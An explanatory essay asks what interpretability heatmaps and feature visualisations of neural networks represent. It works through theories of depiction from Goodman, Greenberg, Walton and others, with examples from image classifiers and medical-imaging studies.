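# What Interpretability Visualisations of Neural Networks Represent

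## What are heatmaps and feature visualisations, and what is disputed about them?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. Reading the weights one by one explains very little, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs, often work with images. A heatmap colours the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to an output. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image made to activate one part of the network as strongly as possible. Both look like pictures of something, but there is dispute about what they show and whether they should be called pictures.

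### Inside an image classifier

The simplest case is a network that sorts photographs into classes. It takes a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for red, green and blue, and outputs one score per class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained such a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They write $S_c(I)$ for the score an image $I$ gets for class $c$.

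A network turns pixels into scores through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple rule to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The number a component produces for a given input is its activation, and any component with a measurable activation counts as a unit. A unit can be a single neuron, which computes its sum at one position in the image, or a channel, which is the full set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions. It can also be a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the activations in a layer that researchers treat as one quantity.

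The last layer produces the raw class scores, or logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "dog" a logit of 5 and "cat" a logit of 4. The probability of "dog" is then about 73%. If the "cat" logit drops to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 98%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues worked with logits rather than probabilities for this reason.

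Most of these images are made using gradients. Suppose that raising the green value of one pixel in a photograph by 0.01 raises the logit for "dog" by 0.03. The ratio of the two changes, 3, is one entry of the gradient, and the full gradient is the list of such ratios for every number in the image. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, and it does so as easily for the activation of an inner unit as for a class score.

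Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient to measure importance by starting from a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one photograph, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The argument holds only for small changes. The gradient predicts how the score would change if a pixel turned slightly greener, but not how it would change if someone removed the dog from the photograph.

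### A heatmap and a feature visualisation

A typical recent heatmap appears in *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection*, which presents a system for lung cancer screening. The figure shows grey slices through a patient's chest beside the same slices overlaid with colour. Red marks the regions that contributed most to the cancer classification, and cooler colours mark regions that contributed less. The colours represent numbers called attributions, one for each part of the scan. Simonyan and colleagues made some of the earliest heatmaps for deep image classifiers in 2013, ranking a photograph's pixels by the size of the class score's gradient. Other methods cover up part of the input and record how the score changes.

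Feature visualisation is older. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to see what a unit deep inside a network computes. They started from an image of random noise, calculated the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, moved the pixels a step in that direction, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising by much. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout. The images were small, 28 by 28 pixels for a network trained on handwritten digits. They tried nine random starting points per unit, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation isn't guaranteed to have a single peak.

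Today's colourful feature visualisations owe much to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which refined the procedure and applied it to every channel of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For unit 143 in a middle layer, the first synthesised image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then used the optimisation to produce several images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, but all had the texture of fur. The training photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

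According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), heatmaps are meant to explain a network's response to an individual input, while feature visualisations are meant to explain what a unit is sensitive to in general.

Heatmaps and feature visualisation are both in current use. Heatmaps have spread well beyond computer science, including into medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of AI systems for medical images, and *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* cites a recent review reporting that visual explanations still dominate diagnostic radiology. Feature visualisation remains a research tool. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses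 a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. *ADAPT* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, optimising a text prompt instead of an image.

### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside a system that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, proposed applying this distinction to neural networks, where the vehicle might be the activation of a unit or a direction in a layer, and the content might be dog heads, curves or the property of having fur.

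Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for what a network represents and for the parts of the network that represent it. Williams collected examples from two influential papers. *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), which is about vision networks, states that "features are connected by weights", which can be true only of things inside the network. It also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which is about how networks pack many features into few neurons, likewise uses the word for both the colour red and curve detectors. The ambiguity matters because what a network represents and which of its parts represent it are separate research questions, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points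 out, and answering one may not answer the other.

The name "feature visualisation" is itself ambiguous, since it might mean an image of a unit or an image of what the unit responds to, such as dog fur. Erhan and colleagues already described both relations. They wanted insight into what a unit "represents", and they hoped that the pattern with the highest activation would be a good "first-order representation of what a unit is doing". So the unit stands for something in the input, and the image stands for the unit. An image could succeed at one of these and fail at the other. Using three separate terms avoids the confusion. "Unit" names the part of the network, "feature" names only the property of inputs to which a unit responds, and "aspect" names a visible property of the visualisation itself, such as its hue, brightness, texture or the position of a patch.

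Even when the terms are defined, it remains disputed what a unit represents, or whether it represents anything. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation, and decline to offer a single definition. In the most permissive usage, which is common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. Unit 143 would then represent both dog fur and fur-coloured spoons, and there would be no reason to call its response to the spoon a mistake. Stricter usages require that the information be useful to the system's goals and in a format the system could use, or that later stages actually use it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a whole network can represent its subject matter in the loose way a highly idealised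 scientific model does, but sees no good reason to assign a meaning in the world to each inner part. If he is right, a feature visualisation may accurately show what excites a unit even though the unit itself represents nothing.

### What is in dispute

What does such an image refer to? By what relation does it refer to it? And which of its aspects carry meaning?

What a heatmap represents can be unclear, even in the founding papers. Simonyan and colleagues introduce their map as a ranking of pixels by influence on the class score, which is a fact about the network. A page later they write that the maps "encode the location of the object", which is a fact about the photograph, and they use the maps to find objects. The pixels that most influence the score often lie on the object, but they don't have to. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025)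 compares heatmaps of where in the image an inner unit is active with heatmaps of which patches cause that activity. The two frequently differed for the same unit. For example, a unit that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Both kinds of heatmap appear as patches of colour over a photograph, so a viewer can't tell from the colours which kind they are looking at.

A portrait is usually thought to stand for its sitter by resemblance, a word stands for a thing by convention, and a footprint is evidence of a foot because a foot made it. Heatmaps and feature visualisations seem to combine all three relations. In a heatmap, red stands for a large number by convention, but the position of a red patch matches a position in the scan. The feature visualisation for unit 143 resembles fur, not the unit itself. Both kinds of image are also calculated from the network, much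 as a footprint is made by a foot, so a different network would normally have produced a different image.

Answering the question about aspects requires a rule for which visible properties represent which facts, like the key to a map. The eyes in the first image for unit 143 caught the viewer's attention but turned out to reveal little about the unit. In a heatmap, the hue surely represents something. It is less clear whether the soft outline of a red patch does too, and a doctor who compares that outline with the edge of a tumour is assuming that it does.

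Experts can disagree about what a heatmap highlights. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) made heatmaps for 20 lung scans, using an AI system that scores scans for malignancy. They covered each scan block by block and recorded how the score changed. They then asked 36 radiologists to describe the highlighted regions in their usual professional vocabulary. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only 5 of 41 regions. Some of this disagreement surely comes from the scans, which are hard to read even without a heatmap, and the experiment does not separate it from disagreement caused by the heatmaps.

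The researchers told the radiologists that the heatmap's colours, from blue to red, showed low to high probability of abnormality. But the map recorded changes in the system's score, and a region can affect that score without being diseased. Two radiologists could therefore read the heatmap differently when looking at one of the three benign scans that the system had misclassified as malignant. One follows the instructions and takes a red patch to mean that the tissue there is probably abnormal. The other knows how the map was made and takes the patch to mean that the score depends on that region. The first radiologist may well be wrong about the patient, while the heatmap, read the second way, may accurately record where the network's error came from. Inspecting the patch more closely won't settle which reading is right, because the radiologists disagree about what the colours mean and whether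 the image describes the patient or the network.

Few works address such disagreements directly. Philosophers and scientists who write about representation in neural networks, such as Williams, Baker and Duede, mostly ask what the network or its parts represent, and say much less about the images that researchers make of them. The literature on how pictures in general represent is extensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces philosophers' interest in the subject largely to *Art and Illusion* (1960), by the art historian Ernst Gombrich, and *Languages of Art* (1968), by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argues that depiction is entirely conventional. Most arguments about heatmaps and feature visualisations therefore have to rely on general theories of representation that were not developed to explain such images.

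## What is the difference between representing by resemblance and by convention?

Blumson, in *Defining Depiction*, calls it a platitude that pictures represent by resemblance and words by convention. If the platitude is true, we can start to work out how a heatmap or a feature visualisation represents by checking whether it looks like its target. Goodman thought the platitude was false. Hopkins (2023), in *Design & Syntax in Pictures*, describes a debate in which Goodman stressed that pictures are symbols, while Gombrich and the philosopher Richard Wollheim stressed that people understand them by seeing.

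### Goodman's case against resemblance

Goodman argues that one thing can resemble another without representing it. Everything resembles itself perfectly, but few things represent themselves. Resemblance is also symmetrical. If a painting resembles the Duke of Wellington, then the Duke resembles the painting just as much, but he doesn't represent it. Two cars off the same assembly line are more alike than any portrait and its sitter, but neither car represents the other. *Resemblance as Repleteness* (Barnes, 2006) collects these arguments along with one about John Constable's painting of Marlborough Castle. As a flat canvas covered in paint, it is more like other paintings than it is like the castle, but it represents the castle.

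These objections show only that resemblance isn't enough for representation. A defender could reply that pictures are symbols first, and that resemblance then determines what each one symbolises. But Goodman argues that anything resembles anything else in some respect. A portrait of the Duke in a red coat resembles a tomato in colour and a door in shape. Saying that it resembles the Duke therefore means very little until someone specifies which respects count. Studying the Duke won't settle this, because he is a man, a swarm of atoms and a complex of cells, and no painter can copy all of these at once. Goodman accepts that viewers find likenesses between pictures and their subjects, but he holds that the system of representation they use determines which likenesses they notice.

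Goodman replaces resemblance with denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer, or between the word "blue" and each blue thing. He calls denotation "the core of representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that pictures are then labels, much as words are. A portrait labels one person, and a drawing of an eagle beside a dictionary entry labels every eagle. Drawings of a unicorn and of Pegasus both label nothing, because neither exists, so Goodman distinguishes them by kind. He calls the first a "unicorn-picture", which classifies the drawing without relating it to any animal. What a picture represents is therefore a separate question from what kind of picture it is. According to *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on Goodman, "almost anything may stand for almost anything else". For example, a salt cellar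 can stand for the Duke of Wellington when diners re-enact the Battle of Waterloo.

Some pictures look far more lifelike than others, and Goodman attributes this to habit. A picture counts as realistic when its style is so familiar that viewers read it easily. Accuracy can't explain realism, because puzzle pictures with deliberate mistakes still look realistic. The amount of information can't explain it either. A painter who switches to reverse perspective, in which things get larger with distance, conveys as much as before, but viewers used to ordinary perspective no longer find the picture realistic. For Goodman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "you always need a key to read a picture", and people easily overlook the key they learned from their own culture.

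### Why viewers see a dog and not a cat

Goodman's theory partly explains how a picture of a dog differs from a verbal description of one. It doesn't explain why competent viewers see a dog in one picture and a cat in another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as the fundamental question for any theory of depiction. Goodman says only that some labels have become customary, and he leaves the reasons to historians and anthropologists.

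Custom alone seems too weak an explanation. A learner who knows a hundred words of Hungarian can't work out the next one from them. But someone who knows what giraffes look like will recognise one in a photograph, even if she has only seen photographs of horses and cows before. In *Picturing and Poe's Ligeia*, Holbo (2011) quotes a definition that the philosopher Flint Schier based on this difference. Under this definition, a system is iconic if anyone who has interpreted one of its members can interpret any other, as long as they can recognise the object it represents.

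Goodman could reply that viewers get used to a whole system, such as perspective, and can then apply it to every new picture. That is plausible, but getting used to English doesn't reveal the meaning of a new English word. Pictorial systems must have something that vocabularies lack, and habit doesn't explain what it is. Goodman does say that pictorial systems are dense, meaning roughly that any difference between two marks may matter, but a dense system could still pair its marks with contents at random.

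Barnes quotes a related complaint from the philosopher Dominic Lopes: if likeness is a by-product of habit, Goodman should explain why almost everyone believes otherwise. Barnes tries to help Goodman by suggesting that resemblance comes in degrees and increases with the amount of relevant detail. On this view, Velázquez's *Las Meninas* resembles its subjects more than Picasso's *Guernica* resembles its own. Detail may well improve a likeness, but it can't explain which animal a picture shows, since an artist can paint a cat and a dog in equal detail.

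The philosopher John Hyman answers the symmetry argument by distinguishing two uses of "resembles". In "Darwin resembles Socrates", the verb relates two men, but in "Socrates resembles a satyr" it works more like "is", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If a picture of no particular dog resembles a dog in this second way, no dog has to resemble the picture in return. Hyman (2015) also objects that Goodman treats a theory of depiction as primarily a theory of reference, as though every picture were a portrait. Goodman's logical arguments are strongest for portraits, which have a particular sitter, and much weaker for pictures of no particular dog or cat.

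### Resemblance with something added

Philosophers who still defend resemblance usually accept that it isn't sufficient for representation and look for a further condition. Blumson adds the intentions of the person who made the picture, borrowing from Paul Grice's theory of what speakers mean. According to Grice, a speaker means something by intending to affect her hearers, partly through their recognising that intention. Similarly, someone who draws a dog makes the marks resemble a dog so that viewers can infer from the likeness what she wants them to think of. Catharine Abell also combines resemblance with communicative intentions. On this view, neither of the two cars represents the other, because the manufacturer didn't build either to inform people about the other. In the case of the tomato, the artist's intentions determine which respects of resemblance count.

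An object can be intended as a likeness of something without representing it. Briscoe (2016), in *Depiction, Pictorial Experience, and Vision Science*, gives the example of a decoy duck. Its carver wants it to look like a duck, and it attracts real ducks, but it is a substitute for a duck rather than a representation of one. For a model to represent its original, he argues, people have to use it to guide their actions or beliefs about the original. The guidance also has to be systematic, so that if the model had looked different, its users would have succeeded only if the original had differed in the same respects. An architect's model meets both conditions when clients learn from it what colour the doors will be. A model can also match its original by scale, as when an inch on a blueprint stands for a foot.

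Hopkins defends a version of the resemblance view in which viewers must experience the marks as resembling a dog. Nobody could establish that by measuring the picture and the dog.

### Recognition and seeing-in

Hopkins sets out the form shared by accounts that appeal to the viewer. A picture P depicts an object O if and only if viewers respond to P in a way specific to O, and something about the way P came about makes this response appropriate. The crudest version takes the response to be an illusion of seeing O, but very few pictures produce that illusion. Wollheim takes it to be seeing-in, where a viewer is aware of a marked surface and, at the same time, sees a dog in it. Schier and Lopes take it to be recognition, where the picture triggers the capacity that viewers also use to recognise real dogs. Either way, a picture of a dog differs from a picture of a cat because viewers respond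 to them differently.

The condition about how the picture came about is needed because people also see faces in clouds. Nothing about how a cloud forms makes it correct to see a face in it, or a mistake to see a teapot. The standard of correctness can come from the artist's intention for a painting, and from whatever was in front of the camera for a photograph.

Goodman would object that "there is no innocent eye", since needs and prejudices affect what anyone sees, but a recognition theorist can accept this. If culture influences how people recognise dogs, it will also influence how they recognise pictures of dogs, and the two abilities will remain connected.

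### Greenberg's spectrum from iconic to symbolic

Greenberg (2022), in *The Iconic-Symbolic Spectrum*, looks for the difference between pictures and words in the rules that link signs to contents. His example is a tank that holds between 0 and 4 gallons of water, in whole gallons, and a dial with five settings for reporting the volume. In what he calls System I, every 45 degrees on the dial stands for a gallon:

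$$\text{gallons}(s) = \tfrac{1}{45} \times \text{angle}(s)$$

In System S, someone has paired angles with volumes by rolling a die. A setting of 90° stands for 0 gallons, 180° for 1, 45° for 2, 135° for 3 and 0° for 4. Both systems use the same dial to report the same facts. In System I, a user who knows what 0° and 45° mean can work out what 90° means, but a user of System S has to look it up.

The rule for System I has a single clause for all the signs, and the user calculates the volume from the angle. The rule for System S has a separate clause for each sign, and the user needs the angle only to find the right line in a list. Greenberg calls a rule symbolic if it is a list of this kind. He calls a rule iconic if it is uniform and derives the content from the form of the sign through a "natural dependency". By this he means a mathematical or structural relation, such as multiplication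 or geometrical projection, that works the same way in every case.

Resemblance is then one such relation among many. Its practical advantage, as Greenberg describes in *Beyond Resemblance* (2013), is that a viewer can learn about a scene just by measuring properties of the picture, because the scene has the same ones. But System I is iconic even though the angle of a dial does not resemble a volume of water.

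One sign can combine both kinds of rule. On a seating chart, a list pairs each name with a person, while a uniform spatial rule governs how the names are arranged. A stick figure on a public sign mixes the two more thoroughly, because a fixed pattern of lines always means a person while the angles of the limbs show the posture. Signs therefore fall on a spectrum, and a sign's place on it depends on the rule readers now follow, not on its history. The word "cuckoo" imitates the bird's call, but it would still apply to a cuckoo that only screeched, so Greenberg counts the word as symbolic.

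### Can a convention choose a systematic rule?

System I is also a convention, because the people who use the dial had to agree on a rule and could have chosen a different one. They agreed on a formula, so one agreement covers every setting of the dial, whereas System S needs a separate agreement for each setting. If this is right, Goodman and his opponents were partly arguing about different things. Painters could have adopted reverse perspective, as Goodman says, and the choice between perspectives may be a matter of custom, but it doesn't follow that pictures work like names. Once a community has chosen its perspective, geometry determines where everything goes in a picture. This explains why viewers could understand the first photograph of a giraffe without first being told what it stood for.

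So the choice between resemblance and convention is to some extent a false one. We still need to explain why a particular rule is in force. A dial at 90° bears some simple mathematical relation to countless quantities, so that relation alone doesn't determine that the dial represents the water in this tank. In *Depictive Structure?*, Blumson draws a general moral from cases like this: describing the syntax and semantics of pictures doesn't explain why they have that syntax and semantics. Greenberg answers that the rule in force is the one interpreters actually follow. That is reasonable, but it brings back the intentions and perceptual abilities that the other accounts rely on.

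Hopkins raises a more direct challenge, doubting that pictures follow uniform rules at all. He discusses a well-known image by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, in which a shadow falls across a chequerboard. Two squares are printed in exactly the same grey, but viewers see one as a dark square in the light and the other as a pale square in the shade. If a given shade of grey always stood for a given amount of light, the picture would show equal light coming from both squares, and that isn't what viewers see. One could insist that the picture does depict equal light and that viewers get it wrong. The disagreement is about whether the rule or the viewer's experience determines what the picture depicts. It remains unsettled, and Quilty‐Dunn, in *Visual Icons*, still finds little agreement about what makes a representation iconic.

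### Traces

Photographs introduce a third relation, causal dependence, alongside resemblance and convention. A photograph of a dog looks the way it does because light from the dog reached the film. Kendall Walton argued in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that this distinguishes photographs from paintings. If a painter hallucinates a dog on the lawn, the painting will include a dog, but a photograph taken by someone with the same hallucination will show only the lawn. An image is a trace if its aspects depend causally on its target, and in a photograph this dependence isn't mediated by anyone's beliefs.

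Many traces carry information without being representations. The depth of a paw print depends on the bear's weight, and the number of rings in a trunk depends on the tree's age. Briscoe uses both as examples of natural information, which exists wherever a real connection lets people learn about one thing from another. Representation, he adds, requires the possibility of error, and a paw print can't be in error, although a hunter can misread it.

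Being a trace also differs from being iconic in Greenberg's sense, because his natural dependencies hold between general types, not particular objects. If identical twins in identical clothes are photographed separately, the two prints may match in every aspect. Any rule based on their form will then assign them the same content, but each print is a trace of only one twin. In an earlier version of the theory (Greenberg 2021), "indexical" rules cover such links between particulars and can combine with iconic or symbolic rules. A rain sensor that prints the word "wet" combines an indexical rule with a symbolic one, since the printed word depends causally on the rain but only someone who knows English can read it.

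### A word, a thermometer, a map and a photograph

The word "dog" is the easiest case. It denotes dogs, which is all Goodman requires. The rule linking the word to dogs is one entry in a very long list. The word isn't a picture on any account that requires resemblance or recognition, because it doesn't look like a dog and nobody sees a dog in it. It isn't a trace of dogs either, since anyone can write it without a dog nearby.

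A mercury thermometer shows more clearly how the accounts differ. For Goodman, the column denotes a temperature according to a scale, and the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is conventional. Mercury doesn't look like warm air and nobody sees 30 degrees in it, so resemblance and recognition don't apply. Greenberg still counts thermometers as iconic, because a single formula converts every height into a temperature. The column is also a trace, because heat expands the mercury. If the column gets stuck, the formula still assigns it a temperature, but its height no longer depends on the room's temperature.

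Maps represent partly by resemblance and partly by convention. On Goodman's account, a road map denotes a region, and its legend is the key for reading it. The layout resembles the ground to scale, as Briscoe's blueprint does, but the symbol for a campsite need not look like one. Some viewers will recognise the outline of Italy without help, but not the road numbers. Hopkins describes an analysis by the philosopher John Kulvicki that fits Greenberg's theory well. On this analysis, positions on the map stand for places through a projection, and colours such as blue and yellow mark those places as sea or land. Whether a map is a trace in Walton's sense depends on who or what made it. A surveyor who wrongly believes there is an island will draw it, whereas software that converts satellite images has no such beliefs to affect the map.

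An ordinary photograph of a dog meets the conditions of every account, so the accounts differ only in unusual cases. It denotes the dog, resembles it from one viewpoint and lets viewers recognise it. Greenberg's rule for it combines geometrical projection with a function from colours on the print to colours in the scene. If the camera went off by accident, viewers still recognise the dog, but nobody intended them to infer anything, which is awkward for Blumson's and Abell's accounts. If the film was so overexposed that the print is white all over, light from the dog helped to produce the print, but a cat would have produced the same one. An image therefore needs more than a causal origin to be a trace, because its aspects also have to vary with the target.

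### Tests for an image of a network

On Goodman's account, researchers can let any image denote a unit, whatever it looks like, just as diners can let a salt cellar denote the Duke. But the people who make the image and the people who read it have to use the same key to what it denotes. The lung-scan heatmaps of Gandomkar and colleagues do badly by this standard, because the key given to the radiologists didn't match what the maps recorded.

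Anyone who says an image represents by resemblance has to name visible properties that it shares with its target, so the target must have some. Unit 143 of GoogLeNet has no colour or outline, so the only thing its feature visualisations could depict by resemblance is the feature, fur. The target of a heatmap is a set of attributions, which have no visible properties either, but each belongs to a part of the input and the heatmap preserves their layout. Briscoe's condition of systematicity adds a requirement that researchers could test by experiment. If the images for unit 143 had shown scales instead of fur, people relying on them should have predicted the unit's responses correctly only if it responded to scales.

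To apply a recognition account, researchers would find out what viewers see in the image and then ask what makes it correct to see that. For the first image for unit 143, the standard of correctness has to come from the optimisation, because no artist put the eyes there, and researchers have to specify which parts of the optimisation's output count. Otherwise, seeing eyes in the image is like seeing a face in a cloud, which doesn't represent a face.

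Greenberg's account requires writing down the rule. For a heatmap this is simple. Software turns the attribution $A$ at each position into a colour $c = f(A)$, and as long as different attributions get different colours, a reader can recover them with $A = f^{-1}(c)$. The rule is uniform if $f$ is an orderly colour scale, and turns into a list if someone assigns the colours at random. For a feature visualisation $x^*$ of a unit with activation $a(x)$, the relation is roughly

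$$x^* \approx \arg\max_x a(x),$$

subject to any priors the researchers impose. This is as uniform as projection or multiplication. But Greenberg's rules describe how interpreters get from a sign to its content, and nobody can tell by eye which unit an image maximises. Viewers presumably apply the rule they use for ordinary pictures and arrive at fur.

To find out whether an image is a trace, researchers can change the network and run the same procedure again. The aspects of the image that viewers rely on have to change when the relevant part of the network does; as with the overexposed film, it isn't enough that the network helped to produce the image. Those aspects should also stay much the same when only something incidental changes, such as the random noise from which a feature visualisation starts. Erhan and colleagues did a small check on the effect of this noise by running their procedure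 from different starting points.

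## What do these images refer to?

Suppose a classifier gives a high "elephant" logit to a photograph of an elephant at a waterhole, and a researcher makes a heatmap from the gradient of that logit. The elephant's trunk and a patch of muddy water beside it come out red. Whether the red on the water is a mistake depends on what the heatmap refers to, and it could refer to at least five things.

### Five possible targets for one heatmap

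| Target | How to read the red on the water | When that reading is false |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | Part of the elephant is here | The area shows only water |
| The classifier's function as a whole | The classifier relies on water to recognise elephants | Water makes little difference in most photographs |
| The function's sensitivity at this photograph | Slight changes to these pixels would shift the logit more than equal changes to the blue ones | The logit barely moves when someone makes those changes |
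| A hidden state | Units in an inner layer are active at this position | Those units are inactive there |
| Elephants | Elephants have some connection with muddy water | They have none |

If the software works, a red patch on a heatmap accurately represents the classifier's sensitivity to that part of the photograph, but it would be wrong as a description of the photograph itself. If a researcher finds the patch puzzling, the heatmap may be faulty, the classifier may be faulty, or there may be no fault at all.

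It is easy to confuse the whole function with its sensitivity at one photograph, because both are facts about the classifier. A made-up example shows how far apart they can be. Let $t$ be the amount of trunk-like texture in a photograph and $w$ the amount of muddy water, and let the logit be their product:

$$S = t\,w, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial t} = w, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial w} = t.$$

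In a photograph with $t = 1$ and $w = 3$, the logit is three times as sensitive to the trunk as to the water, so the trunk gets the deeper red. In a photograph with $t = 3$ and $w = 1$, the water gets the deeper red. Both heatmaps show sensitivity correctly, but reading either as a description of the whole function would wrongly suggest that one ingredient counts for more, when the two play the same role in the formula. The sensitivities also don't predict the effect of removing an ingredient. Painting out either one would take the logit from 3 to 0 in both photographs.

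A gradient heatmap of this sort doesn't describe a hidden state. Researchers can make one that does by stretching the activations of an inner layer over the photograph. The two heatmaps look much the same, as did the two kinds of map that Han and colleagues compared.

The researcher may well be able to make the heatmap represent elephants by stipulating that it does, but the stipulation gives nobody a reason to believe anything new about elephants. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that stipulation is enough for any scientific representation, so a salt shaker represents Madagascar if someone says it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) objects that this doesn't explain how anyone could use the salt shaker to learn about Madagascar.

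### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Duede distinguishes model-directed from world-directed interpretations. A model-directed interpretation is about how a network arrives at its outputs, or how it would behave if someone altered the input. A world-directed one is about the things that the data describe. He uses "saliency" to mean the gradient of the loss, not of the class score. The loss measures how wrong an output is, so someone has to supply the right answer before the software can compute it. Duede's kind of heatmap would show which pixels affect the classifier's accuracy on the waterhole photograph, while the researcher's shows which pixels affect the "elephant" logit. Both are model-directed, because the software calculates them from the classifier and one photograph. Elephants in general affect the heatmaps only through what the classifier learned in training.

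Duede accepts that in scientific research, saliency can provide prima facie evidence about which aspects of the world are relevant to a prediction. But he worries about how easily people slide from one kind of interpretation to the other. One of his examples is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, which is the heat taken in or given off when a compound forms from its elements. Its developers examined the activations and found that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede replies that they assumed, without showing, that the layers represent chemistry and don't merely transform numbers. He gives the analogy of a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which represents the painting, not the orchard,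 even though it may preserve most of the painting's visual information.

The reply seems slightly hasty in this case. Chemists knew the periodic table before anyone trained the network, so the match between the table's groups and the activations is at least evidence that the activations track something chemical. Duede could accept that and still deny that tracking something amounts to representing it.

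Duede criticises saliency methods more harshly when researchers apply them to hidden layers. If the resulting heatmap highlights an eagle's beak, its eyes and the sharp contrast between its white head and its body, researchers may conclude that the network recognises eagles by these features. Duede calls such procedures "mercilessly underdetermined", because the same heatmap is compatible with many different accounts of what the network is doing. Inactive units may matter as much as active ones, since the absence of a feature is also informative. The network may be using a shortcut, such as the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Changes too small for people to notice can also make a network misclassify an image with great confidence, which would be odd if it relied on beaks and eyes.

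These arguments aren't equally strong. A heatmap that was cool on the eagle and warm on the background would have exposed the shortcut, which would count in its favour. A heatmap that is warm in all the expected places is harder to interpret. The region containing the beak also contains a curved yellow edge, and colouring the region doesn't show which of the two the network uses.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval raises a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about elephants through the network and its heatmap. Many philosophers think a model represents the world through a relation such as similarity or denotation, which people establish by interpreting parts of the model as standing for parts of the world. Kieval argues that nobody does this with a generic network, whose weights have no agreed interpretation. In his view, methods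 for probing its inner units don't help, because they mainly explain the activity of the model itself. The philosopher Emily Sullivan disagrees, and holds that networks represent in the way highly idealised toy models do. Kieval makes an exception for networks whose designers built theoretical knowledge of the subject into the architecture, but an off-the-shelf elephant classifier isn't one of these. If he is right, it is much safer to say that the heatmap represents the classifier's sensitivity than that it represents elephants. This isn't a problem for a researcher who set out to understand the classifier.

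### Is a feature visualisation a sample?

If researchers feed a feature visualisation back into the network, it strongly activates the unit it is supposed to show. Few other images have this property, which suggests that a feature visualisation might work like a sample. A sample exemplifies a property, and Goodman describes exemplification as "possession plus reference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A blue car and a blue swatch both possess the colour, but only the swatch refers to it.

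No sample exemplifies all of its properties. In *Ways of Worldmaking*, Goodman describes a Mrs Tricias who chooses a fabric from a sample book and orders enough to cover a sofa and a chair, insisting that it be exactly like the sample. The shop sends her several hundred pieces, each two inches by three, with zigzag edges. Some months later she picks out a chocolate cupcake and orders enough for fifty guests, and the bakery, having heard about the fabric, delivers one enormous cake. The swatch exemplified colour and texture but not size or shape. The cupcake exemplified size and shape as well, but not the day it was baked. Which properties a sample exemplifies depends on the circumstances. If somebody asks what an upholsterer's sample is and the shopkeeper holds up the same swatch, it exemplifies its size and zigzag edges too.

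There is a good case for treating the visualisation of unit 143 as a sample. It strongly activates the unit, and researchers publish it under the unit's name for that reason. Any drawing can denote a unit, so denotation alone wouldn't explain why they used optimisation to make the image.

The main difficulty is that readers can't see this property. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, argue that a sample has to give its users access to what it exemplifies. A swatch too small to see doesn't exemplify royal blue in a paint shop. A model ship exemplifies its resistance to water in a towing tank, where engineers can measure it, but not in a travel agent's window. By this standard, a feature visualisation can exemplify strong activation for a researcher who is running the network. Printed in an article, it is more like the ship in the window, because readers can see the fur in the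 image but have to take the activation on trust.

So readers want a sample of something visible that would explain the activation. The comparison with the swatch is less helpful here, because the conventions of upholstery had settled which of the swatch's properties mattered before Mrs Tricias opened the book. Researchers look at a feature visualisation to find out which of its properties matter. It is as if someone had handed her a scrap of cloth that had passed a machine's test, without telling her whether the test was for the colour, the weave or the zigzag edge.

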